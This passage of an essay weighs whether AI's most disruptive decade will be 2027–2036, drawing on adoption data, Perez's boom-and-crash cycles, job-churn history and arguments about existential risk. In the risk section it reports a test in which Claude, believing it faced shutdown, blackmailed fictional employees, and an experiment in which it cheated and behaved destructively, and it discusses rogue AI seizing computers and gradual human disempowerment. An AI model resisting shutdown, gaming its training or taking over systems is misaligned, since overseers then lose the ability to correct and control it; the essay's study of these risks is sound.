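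Twenty years seems too long to close the gap. At Epoch AI's recent figure of 2.6-fold growth a year, chips would match brains in early 2033. If growth in chip output fell to Todd's 56% a year from 2029, the match would come in late 2036. By this test the date has moved closer, though having enough chips would not make AI good enough to use them for every job.

Erdil's forecasts have moved the same way. In *AI Timelines*, an earlier discussion with the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, he gave a median estimate of 40 years until 99% of remote jobs were automated. Although he expects a long wait, he thinks AI could set off explosive growth once it has automated much of the economy, as output pays for more chips, factories and research. If the wait lasts 20 years, the most turbulent decade would probably begin in the 2040s.

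### Why early gains may be hard to see

A firm that reorganises around a new tool invests before it benefits. In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the resulting pattern the productivity J-curve. As Ruan (2026) summarises it in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, a technology with many uses can require large organisational investments that statistics don't initially measure.

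A hypothetical firm has 100 staff and produces $10 million of output a year. It asks ten of them to clean up its data, rewrite its procedures and train their colleagues to use AI. Output falls to $9 million, so productivity appears to fall by 10%. The firm has built something valuable, but its accounts don't record it as an asset. When the ten return to their usual work, output rises to $12 million. Productivity now appears to jump by a third, although the firm is only 20% more productive than at the start.

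The economist Michael Spence expects AI as a whole to follow a J-curve, with returns that depend on adoption across the economy. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* notes that some experienced software developers have taken longer to finish projects with AI tools. This would fit either the early dip of a J-curve or a disappointing technology, so weak productivity figures can't show which explanation is right. If AI does follow a J-curve, the official figures will make the change look later and more sudden than it was.

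### Peak progress before peak disruption

When adoption is slow, the most turbulent decade for AI research comes earlier than the most turbulent decade for everyone else. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60% of all AI progress ever made comes in 2027 to 2031, 30% in 2032 to 2036 and 10% in 2037 to 2041. Suppose also that each advance has 10% of its effect in the five-year period in which it appears, then 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% in the next four periods.

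| Period | Share of AI progress | Share of effects on work and life |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 60% | 6% |
| 2032–2036 | 30% | 15% |
| 2037–2041 | 10% | 31% |
| 2042–2046 | 0 | 26% |
| 2047–2051 | 0 | 16% |
| 2052–2056 | 0 | 5% |
| 2057–2061 | 0 | 1% |

By the end of 2036, AI has made 90% of its progress but had only 21% of its effect. Another 57% of the effect comes in the following decade, even though AI barely improves during that time. The peak is also lower because people adopt each advance over 25 years instead of all at once. If adoption times were spread even more widely, no decade would stand out, as the pure form of the slow-spread view predicts.

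However, later advances might spread faster than earlier ones. A company needs to reorganise less to use an AI that can read its files and operate its existing software. If the delay shrinks over time, people may adopt several generations of AI at once, and the peak would be earlier and sharper than in the table.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access to a model overnight, but access is a poor measure of what they do with it. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months and took roughly another year to reach 200 million. According to Narayanan's World Bank slides, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to 25% more output in each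 of those hours.

One statistic cited for this view also counts against it. Almost a year after OpenAI put reasoning models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began to switch to reasoning automatically, and use jumped without people changing their habits or learning anything new. A product update won't remove other obstacles, such as the law on who may sign a prescription, but the example shows that past adoption rates can be a poor guide to future ones when software can adapt to its users.

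In *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (September 2026), Lambert called AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and thought the whole revolution could take a century. The technology scholar Lee Vinsel, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), described people as adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable. The $100 billion a year that frontier companies earn is consistent with slow adoption, since it is only about 0.1% of world output. But two more years of 5.5-fold annual growth would take it to nearly 3%, which would be hard to reconcile with adoption at the speed of earlier technologies.

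Software is the hardest case for the slow-spread view, because programmers adopted AI agents early and the agents can now carry out very large projects. In May 2026 a team of Google's agents built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Kapoor and Narayanan, writing with several colleagues in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* (2026), replied that the "single prompt" behind it ran to thousands of lines and that Google hadn't defined what counted as human help. They also pointed out that students often write simple operating systems, and that the agents may have copied or memorised that code. But they conceded that the project added to the growing evidence that agents can work alone for very long periods without getting stuck.

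Those objections limit what the project shows about original software, but they don't explain why cheap code would have only slow effects. Narayanan's better reply is that coding was never the main constraint. As it gets cheaper, engineers spend more of their time deciding what to build and checking the results, and demand for software grows. He compares this to translation, where AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. This reply depends on AI staying weak at the rest of the job. If agents also learned to understand customers and make reliable decisions, the work left for people would shrink.

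Kapoor and colleagues are testing that directly for AI research. They gave agents open-ended research problems, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. But Narayanan claimed in July that language models were nowhere near the great leaps of human creativity, and that already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI solved hundreds of important open problems in October. He could answer that we should expect AI to do best in mathematics because proofs can be checked.

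He and Kapoor also accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement in AI would make this more likely. They still think self-improvement wouldn't transform the economy by itself, since a better model can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for years. That argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for work done entirely on computers.

### Slow adoption and sudden shocks

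Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide describes AI's social effects as harder to predict than its technical progress, and they don't claim that the coming years will be calm. Few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, and the widely predicted wave of AI election manipulation didn't arrive. They declined to guess what these effects would look like in three to five years, even if AI stopped improving.

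Some effects can also skip the slow stages. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it relies on AI, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers doesn't. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and their argument about safety relies on stronger defences instead of slow adoption. Governments can act abruptly too. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts that in mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer.

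The next ten years could therefore be very turbulent even while most workplaces change slowly. Kapoor and colleagues expect the transformation to go only as fast as human organisations can change, yet they already call the present a "turbulent period".

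## What earlier technological revolutions did to work, growth and finance

People who expect AI to spread slowly often base their timescale on electricity, steam and other technologies that changed whole economies. The history of these technologies can also test whether turbulence comes first and calm follows. The result depends on the measure, because financial markets, wages and jobs were most turbulent at different times.

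### Perez's cycle of boom, crash and prosperity

Carlota Perez, a Venezuelan-British scholar of innovation, has built a whole theory on the idea that calm follows turbulence. Her 2002 book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* describes five revolutions:

- Machine-made cotton and canals, from the 1770s
- Steam and railways, from the 1830s
- Steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from the 1870s
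- Oil, cars and mass production, from the 1910s
- Computers and telecommunications, from the 1970s

Each technological revolution sets off a surge of development that usually lasts 50 to 60 years, according to Carlota Perez's *Research Project*, a web page about her next book. A surge begins when the industries behind the previous surge run out of ways to raise productivity or find new customers. Their profits fall, so investors look for something new.

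The first half of a surge is the installation period. Speculators pay for many experiments and for new infrastructure, such as railways. Older industries and the regions that depend on them decline, inequality grows, and share prices rise far above what profits justify. Then the market crashes. Perez calls the hard years after the crash the turning point. If governments make the right reforms, a deployment period follows, in which the new technology makes most people better off. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) puts each period at 20 to 30 years.

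Speculators are useful in the first half because they will fund many ideas that fail. In the second half, firms need many customers with steady incomes, and Perez argues that speculation does not create such customers.

The age of mass production fits this pattern well. *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) dates its start to Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. Cars, electrical goods and share prices boomed in the 1920s, until Wall Street crashed in 1929. The Depression put millions out of work and helped bring Hitler to power, and the Second World War followed. Governments then set up welfare states and a stable international monetary system, while new suburbs supplied factories with customers for cars and refrigerators. Perez dates the resulting boom to 1945–1971. On these dates, the crash came 16 years after the first assembly line, and the upheaval lasted 32 years before 26 years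 of prosperity.

### Where AI fits in the cycle

Perez treats AI as the third stage of the computer revolution rather than a new revolution, because it depends on microprocessors and the internet. She compares it to plastics, which changed almost every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the age of mass production. A sixth revolution might later combine AI with biotechnology and new materials.

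Carlota Perez's more recent statements are consistent with this. In Lebdioui's *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (2025), she called AI the "latest addition" to the information revolution. In December 2026, her project page still described AI as a third wave of that revolution and placed the world economy at a turning point. She also expects a crash. The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) quotes her as saying, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash."

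Others who use the same model place AI elsewhere in it. The columnist who interviewed Perez for that article put AI in the installation phase. Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) suggests that AI, if it delivers on its promises, may be the turning point of the internet revolution rather than the start of a new one.

The forecast depends heavily on this placement. If AI is a late stage of the computer revolution, 2027 to 2036 corresponds roughly to the 1930s, and calmer decades could follow. If instead a new revolution began with ChatGPT in 2022 and keeps to the timetable of mass production, 2027 to 2036 would correspond to 1918 to 1927. The crash would then come in 2038 and prosperity not until 2054, so the worst of the turbulence would come after 2036.

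### Objections to long waves

Perez's model belongs to a tradition that goes back to the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev, who in the 1920s described waves lasting about 50 years in prices and interest rates. Most academic economists do not accept that such waves exist. Those who accept them disagree about what causes them and when each one began.

One problem is the small number of cases. Only four or five waves of 50 to 60 years fit into the 255 years since 1771, when Perez's first revolution began. In the interview with Lebdioui, Perez listed three past golden ages: the Victorian boom of 1850 to 1873, the Belle Époque of 1871 to 1914, and the post-war boom. Even if the second half of a surge were equally likely to be better or worse than the first, it would be better in all three cases one time in eight.

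A historian who chooses the dates afterwards has better odds than that, and Perez's dates do vary. She dates the post-war boom from 1945 to 1971 in her essay and from 1950 to 1973 in the interview. The Belle Époque is a bigger problem because it starts in 1871, when the steel revolution had barely begun, and includes the recession of the 1890s, which in her model should come before the golden age.

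Wave theorists also disagree about the present. Daniel Šmihula, who thinks each wave is shorter than the last, dates the end of the information wave to 2015 and tentatively dates the end of the next one to 2035. Perez thinks the information wave is still going after 55 years and has not yet reached its golden age, even though markets crashed in 2000 and 2008. She blames the delay on governments rescuing the financial system without reforming it. That may be right, but if a turning point can last for decades until politicians act, the model can't be used to predict when calm will arrive.

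### When building booms end

The theory's account of crashes has better support, because researchers can count individual booms instead of whole revolutions. William Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that required large amounts of construction. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of these booms ended in a bust, and that share prices in those busts fell by a median of 58% within three years of the peak. Many of the busts were in single industries, such as British bicycle-making in the 1890s, so a bust in one technology need not disrupt a whole economy.

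The price of British railway shares doubled between 1843 and 1845, and investment in railways reached about 7% of national income, according to Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync*. The railways then cost more and earned less than forecast, and by the end of the decade their shares had fallen about 65% from their peak. American railway companies borrowed heavily until they were offering more bonds than investors wanted. EconoFact describes how the bankruptcies that followed brought down one of New York's biggest banks and led to the panic of 1873.

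The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed compares AI with that American boom in Fortune (2026). He puts planned spending on AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year, or 2% to 3% of GDP. That is less than half the share British railways reached, although a handful of companies are doing most of the spending.

AI has some of the features of past busts. Investors can buy shares in companies that work only on AI, and much of the money for data centres is borrowed. But in past busts, companies had built more than customers were paying for, which AI companies have not done so far. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the cost of the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in total. AI companies' sales have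 recently grown much faster than that. Todd thinks sales might level off if AI stays poor at messy tasks. In that case, the industry would have far more data centres than it could pay for.

A crash before 2036 would make the decade turbulent for investors, and for many workers too if it caused a recession. But AI could keep changing the economy after a crash. American companies, for example, laid more railroad track in the 1880s, after the panic of 1873, than in any other decade.

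### Sixty years of slow wage growth

The gains from Britain's Industrial Revolution took a long time to reach workers. Output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but wages adjusted for the cost of living rose by only 12%, according to figures from the economic historian Robert Allen quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause?* (2019). If wages had kept pace with output per worker, workers in 1840 would have earned about 30% more than they did.

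Allen (2009), in *Engels’ pause*, named the period after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1844. Allen's explanation starts with a shortage of capital. The new technology required many new machines and buildings, so people who could pay for them earned high returns. The profit rate doubled, and profits took a larger share of national income at the expense of workers and landowners. Capitalists invested part of these profits. Allen argues that after the middle of the century, the stock of capital caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise in line with output per worker.

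In *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2022) agrees that workers' living standards rose more slowly than output, but finds that their share of national income hardly changed. Both can be true if the goods workers bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made. Suppose a weaver makes 100 yards of cloth and receives wages worth 50 yards. Later the weaver makes 146 yards and receives wages worth 73, which is still half. If cloth has become 23% cheaper relative to bread, those wages buy only 12% more bread. In the working-paper version, Crafts concludes that economists who want a historical case of labour-saving technology seriously reducing labour's share "must look elsewhere".

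On either account, wages took most of a working lifetime to catch up. The delay was a serious harm but not really turbulence, because wages that barely move for decades are easy to predict.

How the stagnation ended may also be a poor guide to AI. In the nineteenth century, more machines generally needed more people to run them, so investment eventually made workers scarcer and better paid. If companies can spend their profits on chips that do the work without workers, more investment might not raise wages in this way.

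### Why factories were slow to gain from electricity

American factories took about forty years to get large productivity gains from electric power. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879, and twenty years later only 3% of American homes had electric lighting. By the early 1920s, factories had electrified about half of their capacity (Deming, Ong and Summers, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, 2024). Manufacturing productivity then rose quickly during the 1920s.

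The delay came mostly from the buildings. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran through the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. The machines had to stand near the shaft, regardless of the order of the work. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and changed nothing else, so they saved little more than fuel.

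The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of production, spread them over a single floor and stop one without stopping the rest. A firm needed a new building and new working methods to get these benefits, and many firms waited until the old factory wore out. If power is 5% of a factory's costs, a motor that halves the power bill saves only 2.5% of total costs, while a layout that lets each worker make a third more cuts the labour cost of each item by a quarter.

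Farmers were also slow to adopt steam. Inventors built steam-powered farm machines in the early 1800s, but farmers began to thresh grain with steam traction engines only in the 1860s. Deming and colleagues report that the engines made threshing more than a hundred times as productive. Adoption still took another half-century, and mechanisation was complete only after petrol tractors arrived in the 1910s and 1920s.

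### Occupational churn since 1880

Deming, Ong and Summers also measured how fast the mix of jobs changed over this history. They sorted American workers into about 20 broad occupations, using census records from 1880 to 2000 and large government surveys after that. For each occupation, they calculated how much its share of all jobs changed over a decade, ignoring whether it rose or fell. They then added up the changes:

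*churn = the sum of |share at the end − share at the start| over all occupations*

For example, sales jobs fell from 10.8% of employment in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business jobs rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds 1.4. Because any share one occupation loses goes to others, total churn is twice the net share of jobs that moved. If farming falls from 40% to 30% of jobs while factory and office work gain five points each, churn is 20 points, but only 10% of jobs have moved.

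The most disrupted period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points, and transport's share fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Professional and office work grew rapidly. The calmest period was 1990 to 2017, despite the arrival of the internet and two stock-market crashes.

These dates fit badly with Perez's cycle:

| Period | Stage in Perez's model | Occupational churn |
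|---|---|---|
| 1880–1900 | Installation of steel and electricity, then a turning point | Higher than in any decade of the computer era |
| 1940–1970 | War, then the golden age of mass production | The highest on record |
| 1990–2017 | Internet boom, two crashes and a long turning point | The lowest on record |

The figure for 1880 to 1900 may be too high, because the 1890 census data are missing, so it covers two decades of change instead of one. The contrast between the other two periods is more reliable. Jobs changed most during the years people remember as prosperous and secure, and least during a period of financial bubbles and growing inequality.

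A high rate of churn can therefore be fairly painless if the new jobs are better than the old ones. In 1964, near the end of the most disrupted period, President Johnson set up a commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income. The expected wave of unemployment did not come, and a larger share of Americans have jobs now than did then. The main change, the decline of farming, was also steady. Farming's share of employment had fallen by about four percentage points per decade since 1880. This was fast but predictable, so much of the churn was not turbulence in the strict sense.

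The index misses some kinds of disruption. A secretary who replaces a typewriter with a computer, or who has to move to another city for work, stays in the same occupation. Deming and colleagues note that leaving farming usually meant leaving home, because most of the new jobs were in towns, and their index does not count the move.

Churn rose around the time of the pandemic. From 2010 to 2019, it was lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s. From 2010 to 2022, it was higher than in any period since the 1970s, and slightly higher again when Deming and colleagues extended the period to 2024. Part of the increase comes from the longer periods, because if jobs shift steadily in one direction, twelve years produce a third more churn than nine. Covid-19 also cut employment in restaurants and personal care, which had only partly recovered by 2024.

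But some of the change began before the pandemic. Retail sales jobs fell by 850,000 between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping, even though the economy added 19 million jobs. Over the same decade, the number of people who stock shelves and pack orders rose by about a million, or nearly 60%. Science, engineering and computing jobs rose from 6.5% of employment in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024. Generative AI can explain little of this, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. In the January 2025 version of *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers still did not know whether the faster pace would last.

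Their work also shows how quickly a calm period can end. In 2017, the last year of the calm, the think tank ITIF told people to stop worrying. Its report, *False Alarmism*, likewise found churn at a historic low, using ITIF's own data for 1850 to 2015.

### How far the comparison holds

Technology was only one cause of the calm periods. The post-war boom came after a world war and depended on strong trade unions, welfare states and the international monetary system. Nobody can know whether mass production would have brought steady prosperity without them. Perez similarly argues that governments had to restrain large companies, reconnect finance with production and reduce inequality before each golden age. The calm after an AI boom would then depend partly on political decisions that nobody has made yet.

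People also disagree about which part of history to use. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that those who expect AI to transform society and those who doubt it disagree less over technical facts than over their assumptions about how technology changes over time. They cite the American historian Henry Adams, who in the 1900s extended the growth of coal production into the future and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Adams was wrong, which is a reason to distrust simple projections of acceleration. But forecasting that AI will take forty years because electricity did is also a projection, and it relies on a technology that needed new buildings.

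The most important difference is that no earlier technology did research on its successor. Electric motors and plastics helped people do research, but people still had to invent the transistor. In Perez's model, this leaves decades for one technology to spread before the next arrives. AI could shorten that gap. If research went ten times as fast and nothing else changed, revolutions would come every five or six years instead of every 55, but each would still take 20 to 30 years to deploy. Four or five would be spreading at once, and the calm second half of one would coincide with the turbulent first half of others. The old pattern is therefore a better guide if AI's contribution to research stays small, or a burst of progress soon reaches a ceiling, than if each acceleration leads to another.

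## Whether danger and conflict would subside afterwards

The railway and the assembly line led to crashes and depressions, but neither could have ended civilisation. An existential risk is a threat of human extinction, or of another disaster from which humanity's prospects never recover. In *Existential risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that, apart from a rare comet or asteroid strike, people probably faced no significant existential risk until they built the atomic bomb.

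According to the time of perils hypothesis, this risk is unusually high now but will fall and stay low if humanity survives the next few centuries. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations on many planets inventing technologies that could destroy them. Some would learn restraint and survive, and others would perish.

Under the hypothesis, the coming decade stands out only if AI concentrates much of the century's risk in it. If a 20% risk over the next hundred years were spread evenly, each decade would carry a risk of about 2.2%, and 2027 to 2036 would be no more dangerous than any of the nine decades after it.

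### Amodei's "rite of passage"

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes the arrival of powerful AI as a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He compares it to 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027 and working ten times as fast as everyone else. They might have hostile aims, or a dictator or terrorists might direct them. Even if they were peaceful, they could put huge numbers of people out of work, and their discoveries could disrupt the world in ways nobody foresaw.

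Misuse of biology is one of Amodei's greatest worries. The few people who can make a dangerous pathogen have usually trained for years and have careers to lose, while most people who want to kill at random lack the skill, which AI could give them. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that language models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Defence is also slower than attack, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment.

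Amodei still thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. He wants AI companies to give their models a stable and decent character, look inside them for hidden faults, block requests for help with bioweapons and publish the problems they find. He wants governments to start with transparency laws and add stricter rules as evidence of danger grows. Democracies would refuse to sell advanced chips to China and use the few years' lead this gave them to build AI more carefully. They would also ban their own use of AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, and tax those who gain most from the AI boom to support everyone else.

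Beyond these measures, Amodei relies on human character. He writes that humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute. The historical record is biased towards such successes, because nobody would be left to write about a failure that ended civilisation.

Most of his measures would help people through the transition, and he gives fewer reasons to expect safety afterwards. One of his own examples, mirror life, might become a danger only after 2036 without help from AI. Mirror life would consist of organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. Existing enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, so they could spread out of control. A group of scientists concluded in 2024 that mirror bacteria could plausibly exist within "one to few decades".

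### Reasons to expect lower risk

Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, has given more reasons. EA Forum's *Time of perils*, a reference entry on a discussion site, quotes a 2022 comment in which he wrote that the risk would quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, if civilisation survived. His reasons are:

- Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters.
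- Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation will stop dangerous germs.
- Countries that stay out of a nuclear war will be able to survive the nuclear winter that follows it.
- Small local supply chains will let an economy regrow after a disaster.
- Settlements in space will survive disasters on Earth.
- Aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals match those of the people it serves, will stop misaligned AI.
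- AI police will be able to enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

AI defenders and AI police matter most, because people and their machines now cause most of the risk. A rogue AI that escaped today might find millions of poorly guarded computers to take over. If trustworthy AI already ran most of the world's chips, factories and weapons, a new rogue AI would be vastly outnumbered. This is the best reason to think that the transition is the dangerous part.

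The timing is much less certain. If robots could double their numbers every year, as Binder estimates, people might build these defences within decades. But Shulman's forecast would also fit a few centuries of danger, in which case the worst decade could be any one of twenty or thirty.

### How far risk has to fall

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines how far, how soon and for how long risk would have to fall. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, the chance of surviving ten centuries is 0.8^10, or 11%. If the risk is 20% in the first century and 0.1% in each later one, the chance is 0.8 × 0.999^9, or 79%. Thorstad's formula also gives the number of further centuries that humanity can expect to survive:

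| Risk of extinction per century | Chance of surviving ten centuries | Expected further centuries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% for ever | 11% | 4 |
| 20% for five centuries, then 0.1% | 33% | 330 |
| 20% for one century, then 1% | 73% | 80 |
| 20% for one century, then 0.1% | 79% | 800 |

Over ten centuries, it hardly matters whether the later risk is 1% or 0.1%, but in the long run it makes a tenfold difference. Thorstad concentrates on the long run because he is answering people who think that preventing extinction matters astronomically more than, say, reducing poverty. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth 16 centuries of human life if the danger lasted two centuries and then fell to 0.1%, but less than half a century if the danger lasted twenty. (One sentence in the paper gives 160 instead of 16, but the formula gives 16.)

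Thorstad doubts that growing wisdom could reduce risk enough. Several countries each contain at least 5% of the world's people. If one of them began to care about all of humanity instead of only its own citizens, preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it. Thorstad considers this increase far too small, since reducing risk from 20% to 0.1% is a 200-fold change. The comparison is loose, though, because twenty times as much concern could reduce risk by more or less than twentyfold.

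He thinks the best argument comes from a 2020 economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which

*risk = δC^ε / H^β*

Here *C* is consumption, *H* is the output of safety work, and the other letters are constants. If *ε* and *β* are both 1, doubling consumption while tripling safety work cuts risk by a third. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should move more workers into safety. Thorstad objects that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the danger. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could push one towards it. Each country is also tempted to let others pay for global safety.

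Space settlement would mainly protect against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the total risk. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 6, and the risk from natural causes at 1 in 10,000. Removing every natural danger would lower the total from 16.67% to 16.66%. A colony on Mars would offer little protection against a superintelligent AI or a pathogen that travellers carried there. Colonies in distant star systems would be safer, but they would take millennia to build.

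Thorstad doesn't assess whether AI itself would end the time of perils. He says in a footnote that the question is too large for the paper, so his criticism doesn't address Shulman's strongest reasons for expecting the danger to subside.

Humanity's expected future can be long even if extinction risk may not fall. Shulman, quoted in David Bernard's *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a lasting safe state. If there is a 50% chance that risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one and a 50% chance that it stays at 20%, humanity can expect about 400 more centuries. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a chance of only 5% or 10% that something will secure humanity's survival. With the same risk levels, a 5% chance gives about 44 centuries. That may be enough to make preventing extinction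 very important, but at those odds the danger would probably continue.

### What the AI-based version assumes

Bernard's report divides the AI-based version of the hypothesis into 18 premises. The last seven mostly concern whether a long future would be good and how much it should count, questions that do not affect whether danger subsides.

Six premises explain why risk is high now. Two of them are that AI able to plan and act strategically is possible and that companies want to release it. Bernard could still doubt both in 2023, but models can now finish a week's work and companies earn about $100 billion a year from them, which largely removes those doubts. Another premise, that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI, is less certain. Bernard notes that language models interpret vague instructions sensibly, which suggests that alignment may be easier than people expected.

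The hypothesis also assumes that some misaligned systems will seek power after their release. In 2023 there was little evidence of this in public models. Amodei has since described a test in which Claude, believing it would be shut down, sometimes blackmailed fictional employees, and he reports that other companies' models often did the same. Critics call such tests artificial, but Amodei also describes an experiment with real training environments in which Claude cheated and then behaved destructively in other ways.

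Permanent control over humanity would go a step beyond such behaviour. In a forecasting tournament that Bernard cites, skilled forecasters and subject experts thought extinction from AI ten to a hundred times less likely than a lesser catastrophe. The final premise about the present is that no other disaster ends civilisation before aligned AI arrives. This seems fairly likely to hold if Ord is right that the risk from engineered pandemics is about 3% over the next century.

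The remaining five premises explain why risk would fall:

- **AI can deal with the other dangers.** It could probably detect a new virus early. Preventing war between great powers is harder, because governments have to accept the solution.
- **Aligned AI keeps misaligned AI in check.** Defenders would have the numbers, but a few rogue systems could still do great damage with a weapon that favours attackers. Amodei also warns that AI systems share training methods, so many could fail in the same way.
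- **AI stays aligned.** It would have to do so through every update and every new generation, and nobody has yet tested this over even one decade.
- **Dangerous people never control obedient AI.** This is the shakiest premise, because an AI that follows any order is exactly what a dictator would want.
- **No unknown danger remains.** Nobody can check this in advance, although there would be fewer surprises if technology levelled off.

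If the five were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 3%. At 75% each it would be 24%, and at 90% it would be 59%. But they are not independent, since AI that could prevent pandemics would probably also be good at finding rogue AI. Calm also doesn't require all five. Later decades would be safer than the coming one if risk fell and stayed lower, even if it remained well above zero.

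### New inventions, new dangers

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons could have been one if anyone had been able to make them in a kitchen, but they turned out to need rare materials and large factories.

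Bostrom doesn't consider this outcome inevitable. He argues that disaster becomes extremely likely if technology keeps advancing while police can't stop determined individuals, countries can't solve global problems together, and at least a few people would use such a weapon. Much stronger policing and global government could prevent it, but they could also make tyranny easier.

If new inventions cause the danger, risk should depend on how quickly they arrive. Suppose, for illustration, that a century of progress at today's rate brings ten risky inventions, each with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it appears. Based on the figures from MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative case, a burst of AI research would produce roughly 300 years of progress in its first decade and 85 in its second. The risk of catastrophe would then be 26% in the first decade and 8% in the second. Danger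 would therefore subside if progress slowed, but would grow each decade if progress kept accelerating.

*The discount rate is not zero*, the forum post Shulman was answering, argues that existing threats persist, people keep creating new ones, and both become easier to use. It estimates that humanity can expect to last another 8,200 years, which corresponds to a constant risk of about 1.2% a century. That is less than a tenth of Ord's estimate of one in six for this century, so someone who accepted both estimates would still expect danger to fall substantially, though not to almost nothing.

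### Harm that builds up quietly

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with one that builds up gradually. In the gradual case, false news, cyberattacks, surveillance and job losses weaken a society's institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed.

Suppose that one serious shock strikes every decade, and that the chance that it causes a collapse starts at 1% and doubles each time. The total risk over five decades is 28%, and about half of it falls in the fifth. Someone who judged the danger by counting shocks would miss this increase, because every decade has one shock. A quiet period after the AI transition would therefore be weak evidence of safety.

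*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without a collapse or rebellion. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to look after people. If AI did most of the work, produced most of the tax revenue and fought the wars, those reasons would weaken. Amodei similarly worries about democracy, which rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people.

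Competition would speed up the process. A firm that let AI make its decisions could beat one that waited for human approval, and its rivals would have to copy it. Successful firms could then lobby for laws that suited them, while AI-made news and entertainment changed what voters wanted. Each loss of human influence would make the others harder to reverse.

But people would still have votes, property and courts, and they could use AI advisers to spot the problem. Whether they could fix it depends mainly on whether any firm or country could slow down without losing too much while its rivals carried on. If none could, people might be harmed without turbulence, losing most of their power over several decades of steady growth and comfortable daily life.

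### Calm that nobody could undo

Shulman's AI police would keep the world safe by making some rules permanent. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Jess Riedel, argues that AGI could keep an institution stable for millions of years, and perhaps far longer. Karnofsky explains in *Weak point in most important century* that past rulers could not do this because they all had to die, and a lot changed whenever power passed to someone else. Digital people need not age, so they could stay in power much longer.

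To last that long, an institution would first have to record its aims in detail and keep the record intact, which computers do well. Suppose it keeps 11 copies, each with a 1% chance of corruption between checks, and uses the majority to correct the rest. If the copies fail independently, the majority will be wrong only about once in two billion checks. But the checks would not catch a flaw that every copy shared from the start, so the method would preserve bad aims as well as good ones.

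The institution would also need AI that pursued those aims faithfully, and enough power to defeat rebels and rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a regime with a machine army and police, which might have that power, and Amodei points out that citizens without powerful AI of their own could hardly resist it. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* adds that widespread space settlement could give defenders a permanent advantage, allowing whoever held a star system to keep it indefinitely.

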